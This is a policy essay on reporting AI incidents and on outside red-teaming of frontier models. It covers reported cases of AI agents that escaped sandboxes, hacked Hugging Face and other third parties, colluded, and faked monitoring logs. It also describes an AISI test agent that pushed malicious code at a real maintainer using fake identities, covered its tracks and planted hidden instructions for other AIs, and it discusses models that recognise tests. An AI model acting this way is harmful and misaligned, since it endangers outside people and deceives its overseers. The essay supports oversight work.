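Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. It published an account on 16 July and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, KQED reported. OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, were behind the attack.

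Ten days later, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) covered a similar admission from Anthropic. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an official told reporters on 31 July that the two companies had informed the European Commission of the incidents before they became public.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about two incidents from May. In one, its agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outsiders revealed both in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but not of these two incidents. In the RubyGems case, independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.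 OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

All of the deadlines above also depend on when the developer discovers the incident. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that agents had begun colluding on the tests. If a 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, the report can still arrive months after the event, and a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. Regulators therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

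### Did any law require a report?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, California's emergency services office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither OpenAI's incident nor the similar ones at Anthropic and Meta triggered the law.

That is probably right for the three categories that require actual harm. The fourth is a closer call, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its elements uncertain. It was unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The incident happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy,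 because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

The METR and Redwood findings came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. Faked activity logs are fairly strong evidence of deception, and Arnold and Llerena did not have that evidence. The last element is still debatable, though an autonomous cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control is the kind of conduct the statute lists under catastrophic risk. A developer could reasonably have read the law either way, and it was initially up to the developer to decide which reading to follow.

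European law is just as unsettled. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably puts the hack outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how to classify a test that escaped its sandbox.

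The better argument for a duty to report in this case is that one of the two models was already on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents. That argument would not apply if the agents had all run on the unreleased model. But the unreleased model was the more capable of the two, so the law may be weakest for the models that officials have most reason to want information about.

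### Which events should count?

Critics of mandatory reporting say that nobody can define an incident well enough. SB 53 gives them some support, since its fourth category of incident depends on contested ideas such as deception. Arnold and Llerena add that a developer must report under that category only if a model both deceived the developer and became more dangerous, but the state needs the report to find out whether either happened.

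They would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even when no harm results. They would also require reports of events likely to change officials' view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. This is an improvement, but "unexpected" leaves nearly as much room for argument as "deceptive". A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is a fair limit for any such law.

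Aviation's reporting rules are more practical because operators do not have to judge whether an event shows an increased risk of a crash before they report it. American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of any accident and of certain listed events, even if everyone lands safely. The listed events include an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, and a crew member who cannot work because of injury or illness.

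A similar list for AI might include cases where a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, gets internet access from an environment built to block it, or falsifies the records that its developer uses to monitor it. It should also include any theft of model weights. The Hugging Face hack would have qualified on three counts. Engineers can usually tell from logs whether such an incident happened, without assessing catastrophic risk.

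When lawmakers leave key terms in a reporting law to be defined later, the definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a cybersecurity law that would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report major cyber incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments, but left an agency to specify which incidents count. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years later there is still no settled definition. It fears the same for frontier AI rules that rely on terms such as "critical safety incident" and "severe risk".

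This is also a problem for Arnold and Llerena's proposal, because they want agencies to refine the definitions through rulemaking. They are right that the list will have to change as models do, but a legislature can put a short list in the statute, effective at once, and let the agency amend it later.

### Too many reports, too few readers

A broader definition could bring an agency more reports than it could handle. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic. The cases ranged from failed attempts to get past a safeguard to successful hijackings of websites, and most had caused no known real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave.

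Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial test where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Reporting each one separately would waste time, but the rate is worth knowing, especially if it rises from one model to the next.

Developers should send the agency an individual report within days when a model reaches a system belonging to someone outside the company. They can list misbehaviour that stays inside a test in a quarterly table. Arnold and Llerena make a similar case for periodic reports, which would also avoid a rush of assessments just before each release. For urgent cases, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details once engineers have dealt with the problem.

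Aviation also has a separate channel for near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a voluntary, confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and controllers report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before analysts use the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

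The system works partly because so many people can file reports that few could be identified from one. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so if a report described hundreds of agents coordinating on a message board, most people in the field would guess which company was involved. California's annual summary of incidents, which the law requires from January 2027 in anonymised and aggregated form, will have the same problem. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes that the 2025 report from Bommasani and colleagues suggested a public registry of AI incidents modelled on those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Naming the company in such a registry would be more honest, because so little anonymity is possible.

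Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Cal OES is mainly an emergency-management agency, and *Trust but Verify* treats how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. The office has at least begun to recruit, since one member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works there. Arnold and Llerena think governments will need outside auditors too and should share reports with federal agencies and allies who can use them. The AI Act already allows the EU to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

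Agencies with little expertise still need reports from developers, because they have little else to learn from, but the reports should be short and well sorted. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours mandated transparency as a first step.

### Self-serving reports

A company that writes the only account of its own failure can choose what to leave out. Almost all the early information about the Hugging Face hack came from OpenAI and the victim, and even the outside investigators worked within limits OpenAI had set. The EU AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) adds that the inquiry raises the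 unresolved question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from tests.

Voluntary disclosure also puts companies that come forward at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A duty that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage, which may help explain why OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after opposing SB 1047, a stricter bill.

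SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, but this prohibition doesn't apply if a company says nothing. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES has received no incident reports, this could mean either that there were no reportable incidents or that companies failed to report them. The state could resolve some of this doubt with little extra work by requiring each large developer to confirm every quarter that it knows of no unreported incident. A developer that hid an incident would then have to make a false statement, which the attorney general can penalise.

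Outsiders can also supply information that the company leaves out. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, and independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to Cal OES, but the office must review only developers' reports, and reviewing the public's is optional. Given the record of 2026, the state should review both.

Finally, an agency needs some power to demand records once it learns of an incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta used a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. A subpoena can obtain much more information than SB 53's short incident form, but Bonta could use one only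 because the hack was already public.

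## How does an outside red team test a model for misuse?

An external red team tries to misuse the model, which gives officials a second source of evidence besides the company's own reports. Those reports cover only what the company's staff noticed and chose to write down.

A red team pursues a goal, such as getting a usable plan for an attack, while a benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks. An audit examines the company's conduct. It might check whether the developer ran all the tests it promised in its safety framework, so a company that had promised very little could pass with a dangerous model. Real exercises often mix these methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, scores them on a fixed set of hacking puzzles and also tests them on simulated networks, where they choose their own route.

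### Choosing an attacker

Suppose a government worries that a new model will help people attack hospitals. The red team first has to decide which attackers to consider, because the same model might greatly expand what a novice can do but add nothing for a foreign intelligence service. A novice needs the model to explain every step and fix mistakes. An experienced gang knows the steps and would use the model to work faster or attack more hospitals at once. An intelligence service has its own experts, so it gains only if the model can do something they can't or can work much faster than they do.

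The team also has to decide how many attempts, how much computing power and how many weeks the attacker gets. It should write down in advance which result would count as alarming. Otherwise a developer keen to release the model can decide afterwards that whatever the team found was tolerable.

### Agreeing on access

Testers who get no special access have to use the product that customers buy, so they can find dangers only after it is on sale. The product's filters and usage limits also apply to them, so they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do without those protections.

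*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access beyond this, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What testers get | Time | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Answers from the unreleased model, its written reasoning, and versions without refusal training or filters; basic facts about training data and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers; a clean result gives only basic assurance |
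| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training of the model on the testers' own data, the probabilities behind its answers, and the filters' responses; details of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the model's maximum ability and of weak points in its safeguards |
| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal workings, to view and alter; full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimate, including abilities that questioning alone would miss |

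The probabilities in AL2 matter because a language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 10,000 tries, on average, to get it once, but one who sees the probabilities can estimate the chance from far fewer tries.

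The case for AL3 is less certain. Looking inside a model has helped researchers find hidden behaviour in open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has tried it on a closed one. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies today and AL1 enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They also match the levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. They accept that others may read the Code differently.

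Giving testers more access also creates more ways for something to leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assess these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. With support from Google and input from 39 experts, they rated each type of access against risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rated permission to change a model's internals the riskiest, because a malicious tester could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Even a tester who can only ask questions could collect enough answers to train a partial copy.

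For example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full weights then ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and no contract could bring them back.

Most of the remedies Hurel and colleagues list are ordinary security practices, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every session, and contract terms that require testers to destroy data. The developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection. With those precautions, AL2 seems a reasonable demand for any model that is a large step up from its predecessor. The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. The definitions of the levels aren't settled either. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but move a model's raw written reasoning from AL1 to AL2.

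### Finding out what the model can do

A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Attackers will have months to improve their methods after release, so testers first try to get the best performance they can from the model, which researchers call elicitation. They use versions that don't refuse requests, give the model suitable software tools, let it work for longer and rerun tests that broke for technical reasons.

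UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, had two parts. In the first, according to UK AISI, the model had to break into small target systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data, a format security professionals call "capture the flag". The second used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long chain of steps.

According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

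The average number of steps the model completes is as informative as the number of runs it finishes, because an attacker who can do the remaining ten steps by hand doesn't need a model that finishes alone. How well the result applies to a real company depends on how closely the simulation matches the company's defences, including whether anyone is watching the network.

A month later the figures were out of date. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts by each version, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck. Finishing "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of progress. An agency that approved a release on the April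 results would have been relying on tests of a weaker version, so a test report should name the exact version tested, and a significant update should trigger a new test.

### Testing the safeguards

Once the team knows what the unprotected model can do, it tries to get the same help from the version that customers will get. The unprotected model comes first because, if it can't give useful help with an attack, it hardly matters whether the team can get past the customer version's refusals.

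Testers usually want to know how much time and skill it takes to get past the safeguards, whether one weakness lets many harmful requests through, and whether the resulting answers are still accurate enough to use. The developer then fixes the weaknesses they found, and the testers try again. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, several versions of their safety filters and documents on known weaknesses. This saves testers from spending a short test rediscovering problems the company already knows about.

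A clean result is easy to overrate.

If a red team makes 300 attempts at misuse and all of them fail, it can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

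An attacker who made 300 attempts at a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that attackers will try the same kinds of things as the testers did. If an attacker thinks of something new, the testers' 300 failures are almost no evidence of whether it will work. This is a good reason to hire testers with different backgrounds and to keep looking for abuse after release.

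### Measuring uplift

A model can give a correct answer about a dangerous subject without making anyone more dangerous, because the same answer may be in a textbook. Uplift trials therefore compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Researchers assign volunteers to the two groups at random, and assessors mark the results without knowing which group each person was in.

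**Illustration: 50 people in each group.** Without the model, 10 of 50 people succeed (20%). With it, 20 of 50 succeed (40%). The gain is 20 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This gives 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50), or 0.20 ± 0.175. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 percentage points.

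The model barely helps at the bottom of that range and nearly triples the success rate at the top. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 11 to 29 points. With ten in each, it would run from about −19 to 59 points, so a trial that small could report "no significant uplift" even if the model doubled people's chances of success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an unusually large trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, so there was no sign of uplift on the main measure. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with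 AI and 55.3% without. The formula above gives a range of about −2 to 29 percentage points for that difference.

That is reassuring about mid-2025 models and complete beginners in a real laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, or about the models of late 2026. The interval for cell culture also includes a substantial benefit. Bengio and colleagues describe a trial in which models without safeguards helped considerably with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can help a lot with one part of a project and little with another.

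Researchers must also decide what the comparison group may use, because "only the internet" could now include last year's models, some of them free to download. If the researchers allow those models, the new model will show less uplift, although the overall danger has not fallen. If they forbid them, the comparison group will lack tools that people outside the study already have. The best solution is probably to add a third group that can use older models.

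### Writing the report

A useful report states which version of the model the team tested, what access the team had, how long it worked and how many attempts it made. It covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and lists what the team had no time to try. Details that would help an attacker belong in a restricted version of the report, subject to any nondisclosure terms the testers have signed.

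Testers may also want to know whether the company's own results agree with theirs. In one example from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a confirmation takes little effort and reveals no secrets, but METR had to take the company's word for it.

### Public exercises

Some red-team exercises are open to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an in-person event at a security conference in 2024, and an exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. *Wired* reported in 2025 that teams at the conference found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, and that the US government had not published the results.

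A large and varied group is good at finding problems that a small expert team would overlook, such as a stereotype that only speakers of one language would recognise. It is poorly suited to testing for weapons risks. It would be unsafe to give the public a model without safeguards and ask them to test whether it can help with a pathogen, and most participants couldn't tell whether its answers were right.

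### Too little time

The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers given three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. The testers have to rely on tests they already have, because there is no time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

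An uplift trial with people cannot be done in a week, since the volunteers alone may need longer than that to do the task. But developers have a fair objection to early testing, because a model can change considerably in its last month and testers may examine something different from what goes on sale. The obvious compromise is to run the slow tests on an early version and repeat the quick ones on the final version. Executive Order 14409 envisages up to 30 days (about 21 business days) of government access, which would leave room for this if the developer offered the full period.

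### The AISI test of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, the agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately left the agents connected to the real internet, because it wanted to know what the models could do with a human attacker's resources and because the agents needed to download tools. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and real people alone, because nobody had seen a clear need to with earlier models.

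UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs, about a fifth of that model's total.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, where the code is public and anyone can propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers and submitted its change on GitHub, which hosted the code. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

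The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

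The activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

These agents used a connection that AISI had given them, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month had escaped from a sandbox. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing filters.

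He is right that the set-up made the incident possible, and AISI largely agrees. It says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. But the model matters too, because agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, while five of the seven models never did so in 44 runs.

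### Replaying the attack

AISI then tried to find out why this had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. This time a simulator answered all the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

One explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it had called the people it was targeting "personas". To test this explanation, the researchers edited the summary the agent relied on to remember its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

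After about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about an attack, it usually answered correctly that the attack would be out of scope and would harm someone real. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence against an honest mistake. Mythos 5 also often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the agent carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded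 finishing tasks too strongly, though they admit they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to show it.

A model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to what it does. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. A red team that only asked questions would have missed these attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios, to see whether the July incident was a fluke. The share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied enormously:

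| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A low figure is less reassuring when models hold back because of practical obstacles, since more capable models may get past them. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning was mostly about such obstacles, such as being unable to set up an account. The reasoning of Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

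### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's later models looked much safer than Mythos 5 in these scenarios, but they were also much more likely to work out that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

An agent that recognizes a test may instead attack more freely than it would in real life. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its rate of 32% might therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had already begun to measure whether models can tell tests from real use, in scenarios where the model works as a research assistant at an AI company.

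Misuse tests have the same weakness. A model that suspects a test might refuse a request that it would grant to a customer, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers can check the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, which is one reason to insist on access to it. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues' only evidence of a model's suspicions came from the model itself.

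### Tests that do harm

Another tester's exercises also reached real targets, as AISI's had. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

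Testers can evidently go months without noticing that a test has gone wrong. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some runs with internet access, and a fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August, while staff were gathering records for METR. A much wider search, of 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. AISI has also gone back through its own records, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts.

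Rules for outside testers have mostly dealt with risks from people rather than from the model. The RUSI framework, published two months before the AISI incident, concentrates on human error and on people who abuse their access. It lists misbehaviour by the model as a separate category but largely leaves it aside. A tester could follow all its advice on passwords, contracts and secure storage and still let an agent attack a third party.

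UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is the right standard for all testers. Any agency that commissions a red team should ask to see these protections before the test begins, since the people at risk have not agreed to take part.

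Tighter controls make tests less realistic. An agent on an imitation internet can't hurt anyone, but it may notice that the internet isn't real, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This is sensible because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

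## Who should appoint the outside testers, and what happens after they report?

Even a careful test achieves little if the company can pick an easy-going tester. Governments and companies have tried or proposed four arrangements for choosing the tester and handling the result:

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
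| Testers hired by the developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer, and others if the contract allows | Developer |
| Government institute, such as AISI or CAISI | Government, if the developer agrees to take part | Taxpayers | Government and developer; the public if the institute publishes | Developer |
| Licensed private assessors, as in the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from among the licence holders | Developer | Commerce Department and developer in full; the public in redacted form | Commerce Secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
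| Industry body under public supervision | The body | Industry | Undecided | Developer at first; later, taking part would be a condition of release |

When the developer hires the testers, it holds nearly all the power. A tester whose findings embarrass the developer may not get access to its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and which let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

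### The American government's testers

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for money, but it still needs their cooperation. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that the agreements cover tests after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its existing August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

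By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to a NIST figure cited in The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). That is a lot for a small office, but outsiders can't tell from the number how thorough the tests were or whether any of them changed a release.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing them.

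The centre has also changed its name twice. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order is probably why the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name in use by 12 October.

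On that date, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November on ABC News, cites two former officials who said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe plans or requests for CAISSI officials to report to the White House.

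Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre would benefit from both, as its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

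The critics have the better argument as long as the centre publishes nothing, because nobody outside can tell whether the testers are influencing the White House or the reverse. The centre's remit adds a second conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research, and that role gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

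AISI has more money and publishes more, but it depends on American companies, and ultimately on Washington, for access to most leading models.

### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that judge how well a developer manages severe risks. Only "very large" developers, those in the bill's top tier for revenue and AI spending, would have to retain one. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules.

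**Getting a licence.** An applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, measurements and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer has made them
- any subcontractors it will use, and the technical qualifications of the people doing the work

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves most of the independence test to regulations, which must require assessors to disclose their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The bill doesn't limit how much of an assessor's income can come from one developer, or require an assessor's employees to wait before taking jobs at companies they have assessed.

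Assessors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Read literally, this standard could be quite permissive. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass easily, though many people would want that risk reduced before release. The test also requires a forecast of economic benefits, which red teams don't know how to make.

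The assessor would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would examine the developer's internal use of its models as well as its products. It would have to report at least every six months and disclose any significant limits on its access. The report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

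The developer would then have 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. Within another seven days, the assessor would give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30 the developer would have to send that opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. If the assessor later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report.

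None of these steps requires the developer to carry out the recommendations. The fines, up to $1 million a day, apply to failures such as refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts. The bill does require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and the scheme's strength depends largely on those rules, which don't yet exist.

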